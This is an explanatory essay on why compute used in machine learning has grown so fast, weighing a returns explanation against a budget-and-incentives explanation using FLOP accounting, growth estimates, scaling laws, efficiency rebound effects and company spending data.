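# Whether compute growth in machine learning reflects capability gains or research incentives and budgets

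## How much compute machine learning uses, and two explanations of its growth

Machine learning builds computer systems by fitting them to data, whereas in older methods programmers wrote out the rules. The fitting takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and researchers call the arithmetic used to develop, train or run a system its compute. Since about 2012, the compute used for the largest systems has grown several-fold a year, compared with the traditional pace for computer chips, known as Moore's law, of doubling every two years.

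This growth has two main explanations. The returns explanation holds that developers buy more compute because it improves results by enough to justify the cost. The budget explanation holds that groups use whatever resources they have, because competition, publication norms and investors reward scale itself. Rising compute use is consistent with both, so telling them apart depends on what the growth consists of.

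### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview, explains as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. For a language model, a system that learns to predict text, a rough count needs only two quantities: N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Engineers call this the forward pass. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, at about twice the cost, or 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

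C = 6ND

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model it released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens. AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs* calculates the training compute as 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in its public database of models.

Developers often don't disclose N and D. In those cases, *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's methods, multiplies the number of chips by the days they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved, typically 30–50% in large runs. For one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilization give 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI treats its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of about 31. Errors of that size may change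 how two models with similar estimates rank, but they would not hide a 10,000-fold increase.

These figures describe the final training run, the single process that produces the finished model. Development compute also includes earlier experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the company never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models took 9.6% of it. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending. The final runs' shares of FLOP would probably be somewhat higher, since chips sit idle more often during experiments.

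Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it answers questions or carries out tasks. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 350 billion FLOP for GPT-3. At that rate, GPT-3 would have to process about 900 billion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as training.

The three quantities can move in different directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's annual spending on development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

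### The growth record

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the first widely read measurement, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It measured growth from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on two graphics processors in under a week, to AlphaGo Zero, a late-2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

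Some readers immediately doubted that the pace could last. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that the AlphaGo Zero experiment cost about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a single experiment would cost $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP at the time, in five or six years.

By 2021 the trend seemed to have broken already. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, collected compute estimates for the largest recent experiments. These showed less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Continuing OpenAI's trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Commenters disputed the estimate for AlphaStar, a game-playing system. An earlier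 calculation was about twelve times higher and would have roughly matched the trend, but Epoch AI later settled on a figure even lower than the post's.

The stall depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero. Carey gives its compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days (about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP). GPT-3, two and a half years later, used only about twice that. Epoch AI revisited the record in May 2024 and treated AlphaGo Zero and a related system as outliers, because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Without them, growth at the frontier still slowed around 2018, but only to about 4.2x a year.

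The Epoch AI table that runs to September 2025 goes further. It lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 250 times below the 2018 figure, with no explanation. If the lower number is right, the largest model in the table up to May 2018 is an image classifier at 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Compute would then have doubled about every five months from AlexNet to that model, and GPT-3 used 36 times as much two years later. On those numbers, growth did not stall, and the 3.4-month doubling time was too short. The unexplained revision is a reason for caution, but the fastest growth estimate and the sharpest slowdown both depend on a single system, AlphaGo Zero.

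Growth has been steadier recently. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The total increase along the trend for the five largest models is about 10,000-fold.

| Source | Models covered | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
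|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Selected large runs | 2012–2017 | about 10x | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | about 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020–Nov. 2026 | 5x | 5.2 months |

### Which models are in the data

These series cover selected models, so they don't show how much compute an ordinary research group uses. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the analysis behind the 2018 announcement, covers results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. Epoch AI counts a model as "notable" if it has a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance, or a product with significant use.

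OpenAI itself listed important work that used very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which came out the same year. The first generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

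Machine learning compute is used by two populations: the handful of companies that train the largest models, and the thousands of university and industry groups that publish at conferences. Studying each takes different data. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), for instance, examines the graphics processors that authors report using in language-processing papers. An explanation could be right for only one population. Frontier companies might buy compute for the gains it brings while ordinary groups use whatever their grants allow, or the reverse.

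The selection also favors successful runs, because fame, citations and record scores are themselves results. A very large run that failed is unlikely to appear in the data. A chart of notable models therefore makes big spending look more reliably successful than it was, and makes the returns explanation look better supported than it is.

The series also leave out most of the world's computing. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using only 10–15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide for all purposes. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, half the rate for the largest language-model runs.

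### The explanations

According to the returns explanation, developers use more compute because it improves performance. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", and Epoch AI now makes the same case on its trends page. The gains need not be proportional, since a developer can rationally spend ten times as much for a modest improvement if that improvement makes the product worth paying for.

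According to the budget explanation, funding and incentives drive the growth in compute. A laboratory with a larger grant runs larger experiments, reviewers expect comparisons at the scale other papers used, and investors think a company is falling behind if it trains a smaller model than its rivals. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has argued along these lines. People who hold this view can still believe that compute is useful, but they think its use would have grown much as it did even with weaker results.

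OpenAI's 2018 analysis attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. That willingness does not separate the two explanations, because people pay for things that work and also for things their competitors have. The longer history counts slightly against the budget explanation. Funding for AI went through booms and busts before 2012, and OpenAI found that they had little effect on the compute used to train models. However, those early compute estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and hardware limits may have mattered more than budgets.

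The two explanations can be combined, since results attract budgets, which produce further results. Epoch AI offers an explanation of this kind for the slowdown around 2018, though it says it is not confident in it. In its account, experiments before then were small relative to the hardware available. Developers saw that their methods improved with scale and quickly used more of that hardware, until runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. Access to hardware then set the pace of growth.

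### Cause and measure

Discussions of compute growth often merge the question of what causes it with the question of whether it measures progress. Compute could grow entirely because it improves models and still be a poor measure of how far the field has come, since better methods also raise performance. A company could also buy chips for prestige and get a much better model by using them.

Algorithmic progress is the name for improvements in methods or data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency:

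Physical compute grows 4x, and better methods make each FLOP go 3x as far.  
Effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12x.

Counting only the chips in this example would miss a threefold gain. In a real case, GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that new techniques for training models to reason, applied after the main phase of training on text, let developers cut the compute for that main phase roughly tenfold at the same performance. OpenAI could therefore release a stronger model from a smaller run. Competition also favored a smaller run, because scaling the new techniques up to GPT-4.5's size would have taken time that OpenAI did not have. The budget explanation treats pressure from rivals as a reason to use more compute, but here it probably held down the size of a final run.

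Increasingly, the largest models are not the best ones. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing 5x a year. Grok 4, released by the company xAI in July 2025, is the largest run in Epoch AI's records at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* relayed a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A reply pointed out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

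thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI has since proposed a different measure and wants developers to compare models by perplexity. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It would capture gains from better methods as well as from more chips, at least in the first phase of training. It would miss gains from the later phase, which accounts for nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on the company's own chart.

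## What each explanation predicts

A developer who buys compute for its returns stops when the next dollar's worth no longer pays for itself, while a group that expands to fill its budget stops when the money runs out. In ordinary times the two may run experiments of the same size, so the useful evidence is how they react when returns fall, when methods improve, or when money or access is suddenly gained or lost.

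### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that more compute makes AI systems more capable comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human knowledge of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because adding human knowledge always helps in the short term, so researchers are tempted to keep doing it.

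Sutton's underlying reason is that the cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, so a method that is too expensive today will soon be affordable. On that reasoning, a laboratory with a constant budget would use more compute each year, at about the rate chips improve. But OpenAI calculated in 2018 that doubling every two years would have produced only a 7-fold increase over the period in which the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Moore's law therefore leaves a factor of about 43,000 unexplained, most of which came from running more chips at once.

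Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, call the bitter lesson "partly incorrect" because cheaper computation alone could not have supported the growth in compute, and AI developers have also increased their spending. This objection corrects Sutton's account of where the compute came from, but not the claim that methods which use compute well tend to perform best. That claim is about which methods to work on over decades, so a laboratory could accept it without learning how much compute to buy this year.

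### Scaling laws take the budget as given

Scaling laws estimate the returns to compute. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's loss to the resources used in training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text and is the logarithm of perplexity. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

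Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. With C = 6ND fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves one unknown:

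L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

The best N is where the slope of this curve is zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra, which gives:

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = C/(6 × N_opt)

Since α and β are nearly equal, N and D should both grow roughly as the square root of the compute budget. A developer with 100 times the compute should train a model about 10 times larger on about 10 times more text.

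Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and re-estimated the formula with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. With the new values, the best use of that much compute is a model of about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. The original team had tested nearly that combination with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

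C is an input to this procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the training budget is "often known in advance", because a team knows how many chips it has and for how long. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise describes the formula as intended for choosing N and D with C held constant. The formula includes neither the price of a chip nor the value of a lower loss. One company might calculate that a run of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP would earn back its cost, while another might have enough chips free for three months to do a run of that size. Both would train the same model, so a run sized to its budget is compatible with both explanations.

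To choose C itself, a developer needs two more quantities: V, the value of a model with a given loss, and p, the price of a FLOP. The explanations then become two different rules:

Returns explanation: choose the C that maximizes V(L) − pC.  
Budget explanation: C = M/p, where M is the money available.

Outsiders almost never know V, so they can learn little from a single training run. Developers may not know it well either. *Noisy Quadratic System* reports that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, when fitted to small runs, poorly predicted runs with up to 50 times the compute, and that the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. A company planning a run far larger than any before it has a less reliable forecast than the smooth published curves suggest, and must decide partly on faith.

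Wasteful use of compute is weak evidence for the budget explanation. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed that advice and built models that were, by a later estimate, much too large for their compute budgets. These developers may have cared a great deal about returns but used the wrong formula.

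*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers now deliberately depart from this formula and train a smaller model on much more text, because a smaller model costs less to run for customers. The returns explanation predicts this of a company that watches its costs, but a company could also carefully spend a budget whose size it never justified.

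### Fast growth as evidence of low returns

Another approach is to compare the field's progress with the compute it took. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that if the field's known achievements had taken far more compute than people realized, then each unit of compute had contributed less than they thought. Many readers had drawn the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's 2018 figures and expected much more capable systems soon.

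To calculate the size of the correction, suppose an observer assumed that compute followed Moore's law, doubling three times in six years for an 8-fold increase. Let G be the progress over that period. On a logarithmic scale, an 8-fold increase is 0.90 of a tenfold step, and a 300,000-fold increase is 5.48 steps.

Assumed gain per tenfold increase: G/0.90 = 1.11G  
Actual gain per tenfold increase: G/5.48 = 0.18G

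The actual gain is about six times smaller, though the result depends somewhat on the version of Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's original wording, which used an 18-month doubling and a 12-fold increase. With that figure, the gain is about five times smaller. Better methods also produced some of G, but that doesn't change the ratio if the observer credits them with the same share in both cases.

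Garfinkel added that growth this fast could not last, citing Carey's cost projections, and expected progress to slow "pretty soon". He pointed out that people in other fields see such trends as bad news. In drug research, the number of new drugs has stayed roughly steady while spending has grown exponentially and the tools have improved, a pattern known as Eroom's law (Moore spelled backwards). Economists have described similar problems in agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing. Garfinkel argued that anyone who sees rising inputs as good news only in AI should have a clear reason for treating AI differently.

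Garfinkel himself offered one possible reason, which is that if systems would match the human brain at some threshold of compute, faster growth would mean reaching it sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. This argument requires a credible estimate of the threshold, enough growth to reach it before money runs out, and reason to think that this much compute would be nearly sufficient. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three. He also noted that OpenAI had measured only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, the figures are weak evidence either way.

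*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, replied with the equation capability = compute × algorithms. Someone who learns that compute is higher than expected has to revise their estimate of either capability or algorithms. Garfinkel held capability fixed and lowered the estimate of algorithms. But nobody can measure capability exactly, so one could instead conclude that systems were already more capable than they looked. The post conceded that Garfinkel's revision was probably the right default. That seems fair for 2018, when the systems in question had clear scores in games and image recognition that left little room for hidden ability.

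Frontier compute has kept growing and the models have kept improving, without the slowdown Garfinkel expected. His arithmetic still corrects estimates that assumed slower compute growth, but it concerns how much a given amount of compute achieves, not why people buy it. A return one-sixth as large as expected can still exceed the cost. Similarly, drug companies may keep spending more per drug as long as each new drug earns enough.

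### Poor returns in loss, good returns in money

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, found equally weak returns in the scaling laws themselves. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, he defines accuracy, a, as 1 divided by the loss. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, accuracy rises as the 20th root of compute. Turned around, the compute needed for a given accuracy is:

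C = k × a²⁰

Doubling accuracy takes about a million (2²⁰) times more compute. Better algorithms reduce k by a factor of about 3 each year but leave the exponent at 20. Computer scientists would normally treat a problem whose compute requirements grew this steeply as close to intractable.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts even smaller returns to compute, because it includes a term, E, below which loss cannot fall. With the re-estimated values, E is 1.817 and the loss at Gopher's budget is 1.974. Ten times the compute brings the loss to 1.921, and a hundred times to 1.886. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that compute can still remove, and no budget could halve the total. Loss is therefore a strange unit for judging value. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. Ord describes each step as a very perceptible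 leap, even though the change in loss was modest.

Ord answers the paradox by arguing that financial returns need not track improvements in loss. When the scaling laws appeared, the largest experiments were small enough that a big company could afford runs thousands of times larger, and a system able to do much of the world's work would be worth far more than those runs cost. Revenue might also rise very quickly with technical quality. If it grew proportionally faster than compute, each extra dollar would earn more than the one before, and a few companies would each invest as much as they could.

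The explanations are hard to tell apart in that last case, because a company would spend everything it can raise whether it has increasing returns or expands to fill its budget.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a mechanism that could turn small technical gains into large economic ones. Suppose a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is:

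H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the task can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation, even though the model can finish tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that models never correct them. To test models in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even though nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly. But the models also made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Making models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason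 before answering did, so part of the improvement came from inference compute. Whether the improvement justifies the cost depends on whether customers will pay more for longer tasks, which Sinha and colleagues assume but do not test.

Returns also differ between kinds of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that 100 times more inference compute typically raises scores on a mathematics test from 20% to 80%, while reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute for the same gain. Reinforcement learning is the later phase of training, in which language models are trained on problems with checkable answers. The early gains added little to total training compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the compute used for the initial training on text increases the total by less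 than a tenth. Once the two phases use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the compute of the initial training.

If Ord is right, a developer that buys compute for its returns should at that point move money into something else, such as inference or more text. A developer that buys compute because it is expected to announce a bigger run each year has less reason to switch. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. The exact exchange rate may well be wrong, but the prediction about moving money doesn't depend on it.

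### Scale as a norm

All of these arguments assume that someone weighs results against costs. Varoquaux and colleagues describe a field that has partly stopped doing this. They trace the habit to AlexNet, whose creators wrote in 2012 that faster processors and larger datasets would improve their results. That observation became a general expectation, and they argue that several incentives now reinforce it.

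A handful of benchmarks define the state of the art, and researchers now prefer to set records on them by scaling up. Records in turn influence paper awards, funding and tenure. Reviewers ask for large-scale experiments, and good scientific practice requires repeating runs to choose settings fairly. These demands push costs beyond what most university laboratories can pay. The laboratories turn to companies for computing, and researchers who depend on those companies have less reason to question whether scale is necessary. Outside research, large technology firms carry so much weight in stock indexes that, in the paper's words, there are "market incentives, divorced from scientific imperatives" to keep scaling up.

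Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale is useful in some cases, but argue that researchers use it well past the point where it helps, and they report that performance levels off on a range of tasks. The weakness of the norms argument is that most of its links also fit the returns explanation. A benchmark record is also a gain in performance. A reviewer who asks for a larger experiment may be enforcing a custom, or may know that many improvements found in small models vanish in big ones. Evidence for the budget explanation has to show that researchers are rewarded for scale beyond the performance it brings, for instance that papers win awards for large experiments when smaller ones would have answered the same question.

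Norms can make a university group want more compute, but how much it gets still depends on its grants. The argument therefore predicts that ordinary research groups will use much less compute than they say they need, and that their use will rise quickly whenever money allows.

The paper also discusses companies that apply machine learning to narrow business goals. The travel company Booking.com found that beyond a certain point, better model performance stopped adding business value, and efficiency and robustness mattered more. According to industry surveys cited in the paper, companies most often use linear models and decision trees, which need little compute. These companies can measure what a model earns them, and they behave much as the returns explanation predicts. Academic researchers have no equivalent of revenue for judging when to stop pursuing better performance, so norms can have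 more influence on their choices.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

When a new method does the same work with a third of the compute, total compute use often falls by less than two-thirds, and it can rise, because people demand more of the work when it takes less compute. Economists call this the rebound effect. The case where total use rises is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons.

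The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose prices follow costs and a new method makes compute go three times as far:

Price of each task: falls to 1/3  
Number of tasks demanded: rises by a factor of 3^e  
Compute per task: falls to 1/3  
Total compute: changes by a factor of 3^e × 1/3 = 3^(e−1)

| Price elasticity (e) | Tasks demanded | Total compute |
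|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73x | 0.58x |
| 1 | 3x | 1x |
| 1.5 | 5.20x | 1.73x |

Better algorithms raise compute use only if e is above 1. When chips get cheaper, each task still needs the same number of FLOP, so total compute rises with the number of tasks, by a factor of 3^e, even if demand is weak. A rise in compute after chips get cheaper is therefore unsurprising under almost any theory, while a rise caused by better algorithms would show that demand is strong.

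Varoquaux and colleagues cite AlexNet as an example of the rebound. AlexNet showed that a few graphics processors could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors, which might have made training cheap for everyone. Instead, later developers used far more graphics processors for far longer, and training the newest language models takes millions of processor-hours.

In early 2025, many commentators expected demand for chips to fall because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise, for two reasons. Better algorithms let a company expect more from a very large training run, which makes such runs more attractive. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers buy more of them in place of other things, especially human labor.

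Epoch AI was wary of relying on the Jevons paradox, since studies of modern energy use mostly find that efficiency lowers total consumption. It instead based the argument on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI as AI gets cheaper. If this elasticity is above 1, AI's share of total spending rises as its price falls. As long as AI is only a small part of the economy, the elasticity of substitution is close to the price elasticity in the table, so the two approaches give nearly the same answer.

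As evidence that efficiency gains can increase spending, Epoch AI noted that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year while spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold. Efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce spending, but it may not have caused this rise, because investors might have invested as much or more without it. Epoch AI also described how the effect could reverse. US spending on computing hardware climbed to about 1% of GDP by 2000 as prices collapsed, then shrank relative to the economy once most people had the machines they wanted. Demand for chatbots could saturate in the same way. Demand for systems that replace workers might not, since wages make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware only about 0.6%.

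AI companies now make the rebound argument to their investors and customers. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, writes, "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing." The day before it was published, OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Customers would have to use more than five times as much of that model for their total spending on it to rise, which is a test of whether e is above 1.

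If methods became more efficient, a group with a fixed budget would still buy as many FLOP as it could afford and use the savings for larger experiments. Its compute use would stay the same, as if e were exactly 1, and would change only with its funding or the price of chips.

### Windfalls, cuts and the table of predictions

Most new money in AI goes to groups that have just had good results, which makes the effect of that money hard to measure. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes a cycle in which compute improves models, models bring in revenue, and revenue buys compute. It reports that OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. This cycle is the simplest form of the two-way explanation, but the same growth would appear if revenue paid for compute and compute did little to raise revenue.

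A windfall can help distinguish the two explanations if the money arrives for reasons unrelated to past results. The budget explanation predicts that a group will spend nearly all of it on compute. The returns explanation predicts that the group will compare compute with staff, data and other uses, and buy more compute only where it helps most. Money is a better test than free computing time, because researchers who can't spend cloud credits on anything else will use them even for experiments of little value. The test should measure results as well as spending, because under the returns explanation a group that had been badly short of compute would also spend the windfall on it, but its work should then improve.

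Cuts in access to compute can also help test the explanations. If compute was producing results, groups that lose it should do worse and pay to get it back, whereas if much of it was surplus, their results should hold up. The size of the expected decline depends on the measure, though. According to the re-estimated scaling law, if a team lost nine-tenths of Gopher's budget and divided the rest well between model size and data, its loss would rise only from 1.97 to 2.05. Even the returns explanation therefore predicts a small decline on a technical measure, so researchers need a measure closer to the value of the work, such as which projects a group abandons or whether customers leave.

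| Change | Returns explanation | Budget explanation | When the two look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to compute fall | Spending slows or moves to kinds of compute that still pay | Spending continues while funds and norms support it | Small technical gains become much more valuable |
| Methods become more efficient | Compute use rises if e is above 1 and falls if e is below 1 | Compute use stays at the limit of the budget, and experiments get larger | e is close to 1 |
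| A windfall arrives | Compute rises where it is the best use of the money, and results improve | Compute rises by nearly the full amount, whether or not results improve | The group was badly short of compute |
| Access is cut | Results worsen, and groups pay to restore access | Compute use falls much more than results do | Groups make up the loss with better methods |

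## Company spending: what paid for the growth and how budgets are set

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, running them for longer, or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured all three for models that ranked among the ten largest, starting in 2018. It fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each quantity, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the rates depended on which models were included.

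| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about 27% |

Because the rates multiply, each share is the logarithm of one rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms. The product of the rates is 3.6x a year, somewhat less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack a figure for one of the three. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Other choices of data change the split only a little. With just the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier, but only 22 models have a usable figure for this, and the trend among them was slight.

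Longer runs can't contribute for much longer. A developer that starts a run is committed to the chips and methods of that day, while a rival that starts later gets better ones. Suppose a run starts at time s and must finish at time T, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. The effective compute of the finished run is then proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s), which is largest when the run lasts 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3x a year and the improvement in price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, at 1.35x:

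g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 per year  
1/g = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

On current trends, the largest language-model runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

### The share that is extra spending

The same growth can be counted in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows 5x a year and that the cost of training grows 3.5x. The share of the growth that comes from extra spending is therefore:

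ln(3.5)/ln(5) = 1.25/1.61 = 0.78

The other 22% comes from cheaper computation. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives a 1.43-fold yearly improvement in compute per dollar, between the 1.35x used above and the 1.49x that Epoch AI has measured for AI chips since 2023. The 78% is approximate. Compute might have grown anywhere from 4x to 6x a year, and with spending growth held at 3.5x, the share due to spending would range from 90% at 4x to 70% at 6x.

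At these rates, a developer with a constant budget would have increased its compute about 8.5-fold over six years, while the trend for frontier models amounts to about 15,600-fold. Prices have also improved unevenly. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and hourly chip rents rose in 2026. OpenAI still tripled its data center capacity in 2024 and planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

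This accounting identifies the immediate source of the growth, but not the motive. Spending would rise in the data whether a developer expected a larger run to earn back its cost or spent whatever it had just raised. The figures do rule out that companies kept their budgets steady and relied on cheaper chips for the growth. The next question is who supplied the extra money and what they expected in return.

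### Carey's spending limit

Growth that depends on spending must slow when spending can't keep up. Carey used this reasoning in 2018 to predict that the trend OpenAI had reported could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. For the lower figure, Carey assumed that no private company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google at the time. For the upper figure, Carey assumed that the US government would spend 1% of GDP on one experiment, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and that specialized chips would make compute 1,000 times cheaper than expected.

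The trend ended sooner than OpenAI expected. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee in 2018 that the company expected it to continue for five years. At that pace, the largest training run of 2023 would have used more than 100,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas GPT-4 used roughly 140 times as much.

A lack of money did not stop the trend, however. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's largest run so far cost between $500 million and $1 billion. That is 50 to 100 times Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, but a small fraction of the private limit. If costs had risen even at the slower of Carey's two rates, an experiment in September 2026 would have cost about $7 trillion.

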